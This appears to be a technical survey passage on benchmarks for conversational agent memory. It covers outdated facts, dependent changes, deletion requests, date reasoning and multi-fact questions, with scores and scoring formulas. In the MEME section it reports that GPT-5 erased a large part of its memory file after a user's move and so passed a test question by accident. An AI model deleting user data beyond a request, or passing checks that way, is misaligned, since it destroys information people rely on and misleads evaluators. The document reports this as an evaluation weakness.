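In a status example, a user sets a rule that quarterly bonuses under $1,900 stay in the checking account and those over $6,200 go into a retirement account. The user receives a bonus of $7,017 and says it is going into the retirement account. The next bonus is $1,517. When the user asks whether it will go into the retirement account "like last time", the right answer is that it stays in checking.

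In a sequence example, the user orders 10 snack packs a week, works out that two weeks need 20, and later cuts the weekly amount to 7. A two-week order is now 14, but the only total stated is 20. In a salience example, a research team agrees to feature whichever model has the best score. Its members keep mentioning one model as their reference point, but a single remark late in the history gives another model a better score.

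The anti-trap questions are the controls. They include later mentions that should not change the answer, so an agent that always prefers the newest statement will fail them.

For each question, the builders list three or four plausible answers: the right one, the trap answer a careless reader would give, and one or two neutral alternatives. The agent answers in its own words without seeing this list. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then matches the reply to one of the listed answers or to none. To check the judge, Fan and colleagues used simple text matching on the 28% of replies that named exactly one listed answer word for word. The two methods agreed on 94.1% of those replies.

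The following results are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader. "Other" includes refusals and is what remains after the first two columns.

| What the reader received | Right | Trap answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 14.9% | 64.0% | 21.1% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 14.3% | 59.9% | 25.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 59.9% | 22.4% |
| LightMem | 1.2% | 14.9% | 83.9% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% | 14.6% |

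LightMem, another memory system, gave the fewest trap answers, but only because it seldom gave a recognisable answer. Fan and colleagues could not tell whether LightMem handles this kind of conversation badly or they had connected it imperfectly, so they left it out of their comparisons. For every other method in the table, most wrong answers were traps. Embedding search, the best baseline with the same reader, scored 20.5%, while StateMem, the researchers' own method, scored 36.3%.

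StateMem calls a language model after every turn to extract facts as separate records, note which records depend on others, and mark any records that the new turn replaces. An ordinary program then follows the links and flags any record that may be out of date. The reader receives the active records and an instruction to recalculate the flagged ones. Most of the improvement came from marking replaced records, which raised accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. Overall accuracy was slightly higher without the link-following step, at 37.3%.

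The overall scores overstate how well the baselines track changed facts, because they include the controls. Embedding search answered all 39 anti-trap questions correctly, more than half of its 66 right answers. On the other 283 questions it scored 9.5%, while StateMem scored 29.3%. A system that rarely updates anything will do well on controls, so a tester should report them separately.

StateMem's lead also depends on which model answers the questions. With a weaker model, Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3% and GraphRAG, a graph-based search system from Microsoft, scored 22.4%, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-5.4-Nano scored 27.7% using the full history and no memory system.

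The low scores partly result from how the builders selected scenarios. They kept a trap only if a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed it in at least three of five attempts when given the whole conversation. A stronger model also had to answer correctly in at least two-thirds of its attempts when given only the relevant sessions. The scores therefore measure performance on deliberately difficult cases, not how often assistants use old values in ordinary conversations. The same ideas about careless reading guided the design of both the traps and StateMem, so Fan and colleagues treat StateMem's lead as an upper bound. They ran each configuration once, used only small and medium-sized models, and switched off extended reasoning.

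A variant of the method needs no store. The reader receives the whole conversation along with the search results, lists each relevant value in order with its turn number, and then answers. On a sample of 60 questions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the score for keyword search from 21.7% to 70.0%. A control prompt that included the same conversation but asked only for a summary of the relevant information reached 48.3%, so roughly half of the improvement came from seeing the conversation and taking notes on it, and the rest from tracing the order of the values. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the variant scored about twice as high as StateMem on the same scenarios. For conversations this short, working out the current value when the question was asked worked better than keeping it updated turn by turn.

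### Stale answers when the evidence is complete

Fan and colleagues also looked for this kind of error in LongMemEval. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only the gold evidence for 306 questions, and it got 36 wrong. Two judge models, one from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI, classified each failure. Both labelled 16 of the 36 (44.4%) as "state drift", meaning that the model had relied on a stale or incomplete version of the facts. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 60%, because there were so few failures. Of the other 20 failures, ten were invented answers to questions the model should have declined, nine were answers in the wrong form, and one was a reasoning error.

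The drift label is not very reliable. The DeepSeek judge labeled 63.9% of the failures as drift and GPT-4o labeled 55.6%, and they agreed on only 69.4% of the failures. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37. Two people also classified 12 failures from LongMemEval and another test, chosen to over-represent disputed cases. One person found drift in 1 of the 12 and the other in 3, while the judge had found it in 6.

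The label also covers more than superseded values. In the example Fan and colleagues describe at length, a user mentions three fish tanks, one of them only once, and the model counts two. The user never gave up a tank, so the model missed a fact rather than using an outdated one. Only two of the 16 confirmed cases came from LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, while ten came from questions that combine several sessions. The 44.4% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the share of these failures in which the model used a superseded value.

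### Memora: penalising old facts in longer answers

A closed set of answers suits questions with short replies, but not requests for a restaurant recommendation or a project summary. The Memora benchmark uses checklists for such requests. (Memora is also the name of a memory system, but here it means the benchmark.) For each question, Uddin and colleagues list the current facts that a good response must include and the invalidated facts that it must leave out. Three language models vote on each item. Their verdicts matched human annotators' verdicts 88.3% of the time on average.

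The final score, Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), is

FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − A)), with λ = F / (C + F).

P is the share of current facts that the response includes, and A is the share of invalidated facts that it leaves out. C and F are the numbers of current and invalidated facts on the checklist. The penalty λ(1 − A) equals the number of invalidated facts in the response divided by the total number of facts on the checklist.

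Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan, and the checklist has three current facts to include and one old fact, the Leeds address, to avoid. A plan that uses all four scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Leaving out one current fact would have lowered the score by 1/3, so using an old fact always lowers the score less than omitting a current one. FAMA also does not separate the three outcomes. If the checklist has one current city (Bristol) and one old city (Leeds), "Leeds" and "I don't know" both score 0, while "Leeds or Bristol" scores 0.5, although a lenient judge on another test might mark it fully right. Testers who use FAMA should publish P and A alongside it.

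Scores fell as the histories grew from a week to a quarter. These are the results for questions that ask the agent to recall stored information, on a scale of 0 to 100, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers for every memory system:

| System | Week | Month | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 41.9 | 40.8 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| Nemori | 65.1 | 44.1 | 33.8 |
| MemoryOS | 51.8 | 29.8 | 25.1 |
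| MemoBase | 43.6 | 20.1 | 15.2 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 21.1 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.2, as much history as fits | 25.3 | 19.9 | 23.4 |

Most of this decline comes from missing current facts rather than from including old ones. Uddin and colleagues also add up the scores for recall, recommendation and reasoning questions, for a maximum of 300. Between the weekly and quarterly versions, the six memory systems' average score for including current facts fell from 146.6 to 103.1, while the average penalty for invalidated facts rose from 18.2 to 29.5. The growing penalty accounts for about a fifth of the total drop. The longer versions also have harder questions, which draw on more sessions.

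The penalty still changes some rankings. In the monthly version, MemoryOS and A-Mem included more current facts than Nemori, but Nemori used fewer invalidated ones and ranked above both. Invalidated facts caused the most problems in recommendations. Of 25 sampled failed recommendations from the best memory system, 16 relied on an outdated preference. For example, one suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on to contemporary fiction.

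With extended reasoning off, the average penalty for models that read the history directly fell from 32.6 in the weekly version to 17.8 in the quarterly one. It fell because the longer histories no longer fitted into their context windows, so the models had access to fewer old and current facts, not because they had become better at ignoring old ones. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores old facts unless its score for current facts is high.

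FAMA treats facts the user has deleted the same as facts the user has replaced. Deletions outnumber updates in all three versions of Memora, so much of the penalty may come from facts that have no newer value.

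## Testing deletions and changes that follow from other changes

In the Leeds and Bristol history, the move casts doubt on the 20-minute bus commute, and the user never gives a new figure. Finding the latest statement about the commute doesn't help, because that statement is outdated. The agent has to connect the commute to a separate fact, the move, and it cannot calculate the new commute time as it could the snack-pack total in StateMemBench.

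Most stores do not record such connections. According to *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026), when a fact changes, neither Mem0 nor Zep rechecks the facts that depend on it. In Zep, ending the link between the user and Leeds does not trigger a check on the 20-minute commute.

### Dependencies that the user has stated

*MEME*, released in May 2026, tests changes that follow from other changes, using histories in which the user has stated the dependencies. Its builders drew two directed graphs by hand, one for a person's life, with 39 entities and 34 links, and one for a software project, with 51 entities and 27 links. An entity is anything that can take different values, such as an employer, a medication or a deployment command. A link from one entity to another means that the second depends on the first. The links never form a loop, so a change spreads in one direction and eventually stops.

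For some links, the user states a replacement rule, such as "if I move, I'll take the subway to work". For others, the user says only that one fact depends on another and would change with it. Suppose entity v depends on entity p, and p changes to the new value p\*. The right answer for v is then

v\* = φ(p\*) if the user gave a replacement rule φ for v; otherwise v\* = "uncertain".

The same formula then applies to anything that depends on v. In one episode, the user has tendinitis and states two rules. If the health condition changes, the exercise routine will become yoga twice a week. If the exercise routine changes, the user will work out at Crysthene Pool. Later the user reports that the tendinitis has cleared up. The first rule changes the routine to yoga, which triggers the second rule, so the right answer to "Where do I work out?" is Crysthene Pool, although the user never confirms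 it. If the user had said only that the place depends on the routine, the right answer would be "uncertain".

There are 100 episodes, 50 for each graph, of about 35,000 tokens each. In each episode, five sessions contain the evidence, and the last of these reports the change and asks the agent to forget a different fact. The rest is filler, which the builders screened for conflicts with the planted facts. They invented the names and copied the dependency rules word for word from templates.

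The 684 questions cover six tasks. The averages below are for the six systems that the builders tested.

| Task | What the agent must do | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Recall | Repeat a stored value word for word | 62% |
| Aggregation | Combine facts from several sessions | 23% |
| Tracking | List all past values of one entity in order | 35% |
| Deletion | Stop reporting a fact the user asked it to forget | 17% |
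| Cascade | Give the new value that follows from a stated rule | 3% |
| Absence | Recognise that an old answer has become uncertain | 2% |

The first data release contains ten mislabelled Absence questions. In those episodes the user states the replacement value, so the answer key should give that value instead of "uncertain". The paper's current results exclude the ten questions, but earlier versions included them. Anyone who runs the test on the first release should exclude them too.

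### Credit only for facts the agent knew before

An agent that never stored the commute will say "I don't know" after the move and match the answer key by accident. To avoid rewarding this, *MEME* asks each Cascade, Absence and Deletion question twice, before and after the change or deletion, and gives credit only if both answers are right. For example, if the user asks the agent to forget a pottery hobby, the agent must name pottery before the request and no longer name it afterwards.

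The builders measured how much this rule matters by running embedding search on 40 episodes with different amounts of filler. Without filler, the agent answered 6% of the Absence questions correctly after the change despite having failed the same questions before it. This share rose to 24% with 32,000 tokens of filler and 51% with 128,000. Without the rule, the Absence score would have risen from 16% to 39% to 63%, and the worsening search would have looked like growing caution by the agent. With the rule, the score stayed between 10% and 14%.

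An agent can still pass by forgetting too much. In one episode, GPT-5 kept the user's commute in a memory file. When the user moved, the model rewrote the file, cutting it from 4,440 characters to 236 and erasing the commute and 31 other entries. It then replied that it didn't have the information, which matched the answer key. The before-and-after rule cannot catch this, because the agent did have the fact before the change. A tester should also ask, after the change, about facts that it should not have affected.

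### Why all six systems failed

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini managed the store, where the system needed a model for that, and also served as the reader.

| System | Exact Recall | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 100% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 96% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
| Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep | 3% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
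| MD-flat, one text file that the model edits | 94% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Karpathy Wiki, daily logs compiled into articles | 11% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Full history | 100% | 45% | 3% | 3% |

One-step and two-step Cascade questions both averaged 3%, so long chains of rules do not explain the low scores. The builders traced one question whose answer should have changed from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but all six systems gave the old name. Keyword search and Graphiti had stored the change but ranked it too low to reach the reader. MD-flat had the change in its file but failed to extract it. Karpathy Wiki answered from an article that held the rule and the old name, while the change was in a daily log. With embedding search and Mem0, the reader received the change but still gave the old name.

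The reader's instructions contributed to these last failures. The standard prompt asks for only the value, which leaves little room to work through a rule. Another prompt, tried on 20 episodes, told the reader to find the rule, check whether its source had changed, and then answer. With embedding search, this raised Cascade from 3% to 34% and Absence from 0% to 42%. Mem0 reached 12% and 38% respectively, while MD-flat and Karpathy Wiki stayed at or near zero. The prompt is more useful for diagnosis than as a remedy, because it supplies the method that the test is meant to measure and it lowered Exact Recall with embedding search from 95% to 55%. A strong reader given only the gold evidence solves most of the Cascade questions.

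Other remedies did little for dependent changes:

- Retrieving up to 40 items instead of 5 left Cascade at 2% or below. Absence rose to 22% with keyword search and 24% with embedding search at 20 items, then fell again.
- Replacing the reader with Claude Sonnet 4 moved the Cascade average from 3% to 2%.
- Removing all the filler left both scores near zero in the three systems tested.
- Automatic tuning of the storage and retrieval prompts nearly doubled MD-flat's overall score, from 27% to 52%, but its Cascade and Absence scores did not improve.

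The largest improvement came from having a stronger model manage the store. With Claude Opus 4.7 editing its file, MD-flat reached 32% on Cascade and 60% on Absence in a run of 20 episodes. Opus wrote each rule on a separate line beginning with "Contingency". When a change arrived, it looked for applicable rules and wrote the new values into the file. If there was no replacement rule, it removed the dependent facts and noted that the user needed to confirm them. The reader could then look up the answer without having to infer it. The same model did not help Mem0 or Graphiti, because their extraction steps discarded the wording of the rules.

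This approach cost about $1.52 per episode, roughly 23 times as much as MD-flat with GPT-4.1 mini. It also made other answers worse. Opus paraphrased and reorganised what it stored, and Exact Recall fell from 95% to 60% and Tracking from 70% to 20%. When the builders repeated the experiment three times with a newer reader, Cascade averaged 38% and Absence 43%, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

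### Requests to forget

A deletion test can check whether the agent stops mentioning a fact or whether the fact is gone from the store. *MEME* checks the first. Its judge rejects any reply that reveals the deleted value, including "You asked me to forget about pottery".

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) built a newer test of deletions and corrections from the same episodes and kept the before-and-after rule. The reader was GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. MilaMem, the researchers' own prototype, carried out 47 of 100 deletion requests. Letta, in which a separate agent manages the store, carried out 19. Mem0, HippoRAG 2 and a baseline that kept the history in the model's input carried out none. No system passed more than 3.66% of the 164 correction cases, which required the agent to give only the updated answer for facts that depended on the corrected one. A newer reader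 alone has therefore not solved the problem.

Some of the zeros reflect how the researchers connected the systems to the test. Mem0 can delete a record by its identifier, but their connection did not offer that function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when it receives the exact text. This matters less when testing what happens if a user simply asks for a deletion. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), the request arrives as an ordinary message, and the system must work out what to remove without a separate delete command. Goel and colleagues report that no system fully succeeded on more than 1.5% of those requests. Systems either left the information recoverable or deleted far more than the user asked.

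Deleting the original message may not be enough, because the store can hold the same information elsewhere. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) describes an agent that copies a private code into a summary, where it remains after the user deletes the original message. Indirect evidence can also remain. If the user in the small history asked the agent to forget the filling, deleting the 20 June session would still leave the visit to a dentist in April. *MemCut* (2026) tests this with 456 hand-designed secrets, each with a marked trail of evidence. Even after a language model had picked ten further turns to delete, a reader could recover 39% to 76% of the secrets from what remained. To check whether a fact is gone, a tester should therefore search the store for it and ask indirect questions about it.

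### Changes that the user only implies

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes the stated rules. Each of its 400 scenarios contains an early statement and a later one that implies the first is no longer true. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work later breaks a leg but never says that they have stopped cycling.

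For each scenario, one language model wrote the early statement about an everyday attribute, and another wrote the later statement under instructions not to correct the first openly. After an automatic check, people reviewed every scenario and rejected those in which the connection between the statements was too loose or too obvious. The researchers turned the two statements into conversations within a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens, using filler from LongMemEval that they had screened for conflicts. Because some circumstances are temporary, such as a broken leg, they also checked that the new ones would still apply on the date of the question.

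Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. The last column below shows the same three forms for the commute after the move to Bristol.

| Form of question | Cycling example | Commute example |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Does the user still have a 20-minute bus commute? |
| Presupposes the old fact | Since the user cycles to work, which new route would be scenic? | Since the bus takes 20 minutes, when should the user leave for a nine o'clock meeting? |
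| Sets a task without mentioning either fact | How should I get to the office tomorrow? | When should I set off for work tomorrow? |

In each pair of results, the first figure is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that spread to another attribute. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct | Presupposed | Task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
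| Qwen3.5-27B, full history | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, history with some filler removed | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17% / 3.5% | 1% / 0% | 22% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| CUPMem, the researchers' prototype | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

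A model judge marked the answers and agreed with people on 95.8% of 240 replies. On the task questions, it erred only by rejecting replies that people had accepted, so those scores may be slightly too low.

Goel and colleagues have since repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 69.8% with the history in its input and 10.6% with no history. Every memory system did worse than reading the history directly, with HippoRAG 2 at 56.5%, MilaMem at 56.2%, Mem0 at 48.3% and Letta at 36.4%. Comparisons within this run are fairer than comparisons with the original test, which used different prompts and a different judge, so the increase over Gemini's 55.2% is only a rough measure of progress.

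### Questions that presuppose the outdated fact

In the original test, models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but corrected only 30% when the question assumed the old fact was still true. In one scenario, LightMem correctly answered that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but gave advice about Seattle when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed the user still lived there.

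The wording of such a question affects both search and reading. In the Seattle case, the old memory ranked first and the highest-ranked memory about Austin came tenth. Over the whole test, LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the presupposing questions. Even when it had that evidence, 99% of its answers were wrong, so better search alone would not have been enough.

*MemTrace* (2026) also includes questions whose false premises the agent should correct from memory. In three sets of results, agents corrected 14.6%, 20.1% and 35.1% of these premises, and most failures came from refusing to answer rather than accepting the premise. As with other changed facts, a tester should count the two kinds of failure separately.

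When a new message arrives, CUPMem checks related parts of the store and marks facts that no longer hold. It can also record that a current value is unknown, which is the right treatment for the Bristol commute. CUPMem helped greatly with presupposed facts but much less with tasks. It relies on a fixed list of attributes, and Chao and colleagues describe it as a targeted prototype.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, partly explain the gap. A reply to an open-ended request can depend on an old fact without stating it. A list of weekend activities in Seattle, for instance, may not include the claim that the user lives there, so a program that checks the reply's claims one by one finds nothing to correct. Their system starts from the facts that have changed and checks the draft against each of them. It scored 73.6% on the full set of scenarios, up from 68.6%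 for their earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from checking the changes.

### Applying a stated rule and inferring one

In *MEME*, the user supplies the rule and a program calculates the answer, so the answer key leaves little room for dispute. The agent has to store the rule, notice the change and combine the two. In *STALE*, the agent also has to supply the rule from common sense, such as that a person with a leg in a cast cannot cycle. This is closer to ordinary conversation, but the answer key then depends on a judgement about what follows from the change. In one example, a user who was settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The agent is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user could plausibly be on holiday.

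*MEME* also tested an intermediate case on 20 episodes, keeping the statement that one fact depended on another but removing the warning about what would happen if that other fact changed. Given only the gold evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64% to 20% on Absence and GPT-4.1 mini from 37% to 4%, while their Cascade scores changed little or not at all. These models rarely concluded that an answer had become uncertain unless the user had warned them that it might.

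*MEME* and *STALE* also treat "I don't know" differently. In the commute example, *MEME* would accept it from an agent that had known the old answer. The judge in *STALE* fails an agent that only says it doesn't know when asked whether the old fact still holds. The reply "It was 20 minutes by bus from Leeds, but I don't know your commute from Bristol" would satisfy both tests, and is more useful to the user than "I don't know".

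Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so an agent that doubted every old fact would do well on the direct questions. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this. Each of its 100 cases has a two-step chain of dependent facts and a similar-looking fact that should remain valid. There are also questions about the past, where the old value is still the right answer. The method resembles truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when a reason failed. However, the researchers supply the links between facts, so the results do not show whether a system could find those links in a conversation. In the Leeds and Bristol history, similar controls would check that an agent that doubts the 20-minute commute still knows that the user lived in Leeds in March and has a sister called Ana.

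## Testing questions about time and questions that need several facts

The question "Where did the user live in March?" involves both time and a changed fact. Test builders usually put such questions in one category called temporal reasoning. LongMemEval has 133 questions in this category, and *LycheeMemory V2* describes them as involving the order of events, durations, relative dates and evidence from a limited period. A single score for all of these is of little help to a tester, because an agent can order two events correctly without knowing the date of either.

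### Dating, ordering and measuring intervals

Dating an event means working out when it happened from a phrase such as "on Saturday". Ordering means deciding which of two or more events came first. To measure an interval, the agent has to date two events and then subtract. The Leeds and Bristol history allows a question about each:

| Ability | Question | Right answer | Answer based on session dates |
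|---|---|---|---|
| Dating | When did I move to Bristol? | 30 May | 2 June |
| Ordering | Did I move before I had the tooth filled? | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring an interval | How many days after my move did I have the tooth filled? | 21 | 18 |

An agent that confuses the session date with the event date gets the first and third answers wrong. It still gets the order right because the two events are three weeks apart. An ordering question will therefore reveal a dating error only if the events are close together.

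Interval questions can also miss small errors. LongMemEval's instructions to the judge, reprinted in *StateTree* (2026), allow an answer to be off by one day. An agent could therefore misdate something the user did "yesterday" by a day and still pass, although an answer of 18 would fail.

Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025), in *TReMu*, tested the three abilities separately. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about LoCoMo conversations, then reviewed them by hand and corrected or removed faulty ones, such as those that relied on "the other day". The final set has 264 questions on dating, 102 on ordering and 234 on intervals. These are GPT-4o's scores:

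| What GPT-4o received | Dating | Ordering | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, direct answer | 18.2% | 58.8% | 30.3% |
| Full history, step-by-step reasoning | 67.8% | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| Session summaries, step-by-step reasoning | 51.1% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
| Summaries filed by event date, step-by-step reasoning | 83.3% | 78.4% | 58.5% |
| Summaries filed by event date, with Python for the calculation | 84.5% | 81.4% | 68.4% |

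Filing the summaries by event date raised both the dating and the interval scores by 32 points. Having the model write Python code for the calculation then added ten points on intervals but only one on dating. Wrong dates and wrong arithmetic are therefore separate problems that need different fixes. Comparing columns requires more care, because guessing would score 33% on the ordering questions, which offered three choices, and 20% on the others, which offered five. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

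### Marking the order of several events

BEAM treats event ordering as an ability of its own and asks for whole sequences. An answer can then be partly right, by leaving out an event or swapping two. Goel and colleagues calculate the score as

s = r × (τ + 1) / 2,

where r is the share of the expected events that appear in the answer, and τ is Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the key has four events and the agent lists three of them, with two neighbours swapped. Then r is 0.75, τ is (2 − 1)/3, and the score is 0.5.

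Goel and colleagues count 0.5 as a pass, which is lenient. If an agent found all four events and ordered them at random, 15 of the 24 possible orders would pass. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* replaces r with a measure that also penalises extra events.

The scoring formula affects published totals. *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) reports that scoring answers to ordering questions item by item, as is done for BEAM's other questions, raised the overall score by about four points. Ordering questions make up a tenth of the test, so the score on them must have risen by about 40 points.

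### Searching within a range of dates

Time-aware retrieval adds dates to keyword or embedding search in four steps:

1. During indexing, a language model dates the events in each session. The record of the move gets the event date 30 May as well as the session date 2 June.
2. When a question arrives, a language model turns it into a range of dates. For "Where did I move at the end of May?", the range might be 25 to 31 May 2026.
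3. A program discards the records whose event dates fall outside that range.
4. Keyword or embedding search ranks the remaining records.

If the program filtered by session date instead, it would discard the only session that mentions the move. *Memory-T1* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does filter by session date, and one of its examples shows the risk. In a session on 10 January 2024, a speaker mentions something that happened "last night", so the right answer is 9 January. A filter set to 9 January alone would remove the evidence. The question is also ambiguous, because its opening words, "What time did Emi mention", could equally refer to the date of the remark, 10 January.

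Many events have no exact date. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) gives each event a start and an end that cover every time it could have happened, so an event from "last month" gets a range instead of an invented day. The system also keeps the original messages.

Some questions do not contain enough information to set the date range. Sen and colleagues give the example "What did I do the week after my vacation?" The agent must first search for when the vacation ended, then search for what the user did in the following week.

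### How much date filtering helps

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested time-aware retrieval on the temporal questions in the long version of LongMemEval. Recall rose by an average of 6.8% when each stored item was a session and 11.3% when it was a round. These are relative gains, averaged over two kinds of search key and two values of k. For rounds, recall at 10 rose from 0.550 to 0.722 with one kind of key but fell from 0.499 to 0.495 with the other.

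Those gains also depended on GPT-4o setting the date range. When Llama 3.1 8B set it instead, the model often invented ranges or missed clues about time, and recall fell in seven of the eight comparisons. A wrong range can be worse than no range because later steps cannot recover records that the filter has discarded.

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dialogue Time*, filter by date less strictly. Their system removes monthly summaries from outside the date range but keeps every original message, ranking messages higher if they describe events in the right period. On the short version of LongMemEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, the system answered 69.9% of temporal questions correctly, compared with 63.9% without the filtering and ranking. The difference is eight questions out of 133, small enough that chance could explain it. On questions that combine several sessions, accuracy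 was slightly higher without these steps (71.4%) than with them (69.2%).

Date filtering seems to matter less with a stronger reader model. Sen and colleagues removed the filter from their own system and tested it on 116 LongMemEval questions. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 78.4%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it fell only from 94.8% to 92.2%, a loss of three questions. On the temporal questions, Claude got one more right without the filter. A strong model can presumably compare the dates in the text itself, if the search has found that text.

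A strict filter can also return no records. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), a search limited to a particular time found nothing for two of ten temporal questions. The evaluation excluded those two and reported recall at 10 as 37.5% for the other eight. Counting them as misses would lower recall to 30%, compared with 50% for a search of the records currently marked as valid. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the problem, but they show why a tester should count empty results.

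Searching by date cannot replace searching by content either, because many unrelated things happen in the same week. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) reports that retrieval by time alone was inadequate on LongMemEval and that time helped only in combination with other information.

Narrowing the text does not help every model. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) cut the supplied text down to the period in question on TimeQA, a test of dated facts that does not involve agent memory. On the harder questions, exact-match accuracy rose from 30.0% to 34.1% with GPT-4o but fell from 21.1% to 18.5% with the older GPT-3.5.

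Developers can also help the reader by adding information. *Compare Before You Pack* (2026) gives each session a header with the number of days before the question date and since the previous session, and puts calendar dates beside relative phrases in the text. The calendar dates matter for the move to Bristol. For a question asked on 1 July, the header would place the session 29 days earlier, but the move happened 32 days earlier.

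### Counting and listing

To answer a question that needs several facts, an agent may have to collect similar records or follow links from one record to another. "How many times have I been to the dentist?" requires it to collect records. In the Leeds and Bristol history, the answer is twice, in April and on 20 June, but the June message doesn't contain the word "dentist". An agent that finds only the April visit will answer "once", and nothing it has read will suggest that a visit is missing.

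One missed record is enough to spoil a count. If a search finds each relevant record with probability p, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability pⁿ. For four records and p = 0.9,

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66%. With six records, the largest number of evidence sessions for a LongMemEval question, the figure is 53%. Real searches aren't independent, because records with similar wording tend to be found or missed together. With four records, the true figure could lie anywhere between 60% and 90%.

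Average recall does not show how often a search finds all the evidence for a question that needs several facts. A system with 90% recall may do so for only two-thirds of such questions. Testers should therefore also report the share of questions for which the search found every piece of gold evidence. The number of records retrieved, k, also matters, because a search that returns five records cannot support a count of eight.

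Counts can also come out too high, for example when the user mentions the same appointment in two sessions. Extra records can make the answer key wrong too. Sen and colleagues found a LongMemEval question about how many projects the user has led. The answer in the key is two, but the history clearly describes more than three. A stray project in the filler changes a total, though it would not affect a question about one particular project.

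Extracting facts in advance may help with questions that combine sessions, because it puts scattered remarks into a uniform format. In the 2024 experiments by Wu and colleagues, replacing conversations with extracted facts lowered accuracy overall but consistently raised it on these questions. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, a newer comparison with better search over raw text, did not find this advantage. The best raw-text search answered 74.4% of these questions correctly, and the best memory system 69.4%.

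### Following a chain

In a chain, each fact identifies what to look for next. Suppose a user says in one session that Priya is now their manager, in another that Priya's daughter is called Mei, and in a third that Mei practised the cello all weekend. The user then asks, "What instrument does my manager's daughter play?" The message about the cello shares no words with the question. Embedding search may connect "cello" with "instrument", but it could just as easily return a message about a colleague's guitar.

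Retrieving more records is a natural fix for a missed item in a list. For a chain, it is often better for the agent to search again using what it has just learned. It searches first for the manager, then for Priya's daughter, then for Mei. Sen and colleagues let their agent repeat searches in this way. The probabilities still multiply, so if each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time, and a mistake at the first step means the agent looks for the wrong person in the later ones. But a broken chain can be easier to notice than an incomplete list, because an agent that knows the manager's name but can't find a daughter has a reason to keep looking.

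A search may also find the answer without the facts that show it is correct. Bao and colleagues measured this on *MEME*'s questions about past values and stated replacement rules. They used a language model to check whether the retrieved text contained the required values, and then whether it also contained the order of events or the rules and changes that led to those values.

| System | Required values retrieved | Values and supporting facts retrieved |
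|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 90.5% | 56.4% |
| MemMachine | 84.9% | 48.1% |
| Mem0 | 81.1% | 38.6% |
| MemOS | 88.3% | 21.2% |
| MemU | 59.1% | 5.7% |

MemOS retrieved the values almost as often as RAW-RAG, but it retrieved the supporting facts less than half as often. Measuring recall only by whether the retrieved text contains the final answer would make the two systems seem almost equal.

### What "multi-hop" means in different tests

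Test builders use the labels "multi-hop" and "multi-session" for both collecting and chaining. LongMemEval's multi-session questions ask the agent to add up or compare facts from two or more sessions, so they mostly test collecting, as does the Aggregation task in *MEME*. MemoryAgentBench's multi-hop questions test chaining. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes both the multi-hop and the temporal questions in LoCoMo as combining evidence from widely separated messages, which could mean either collecting or chaining.

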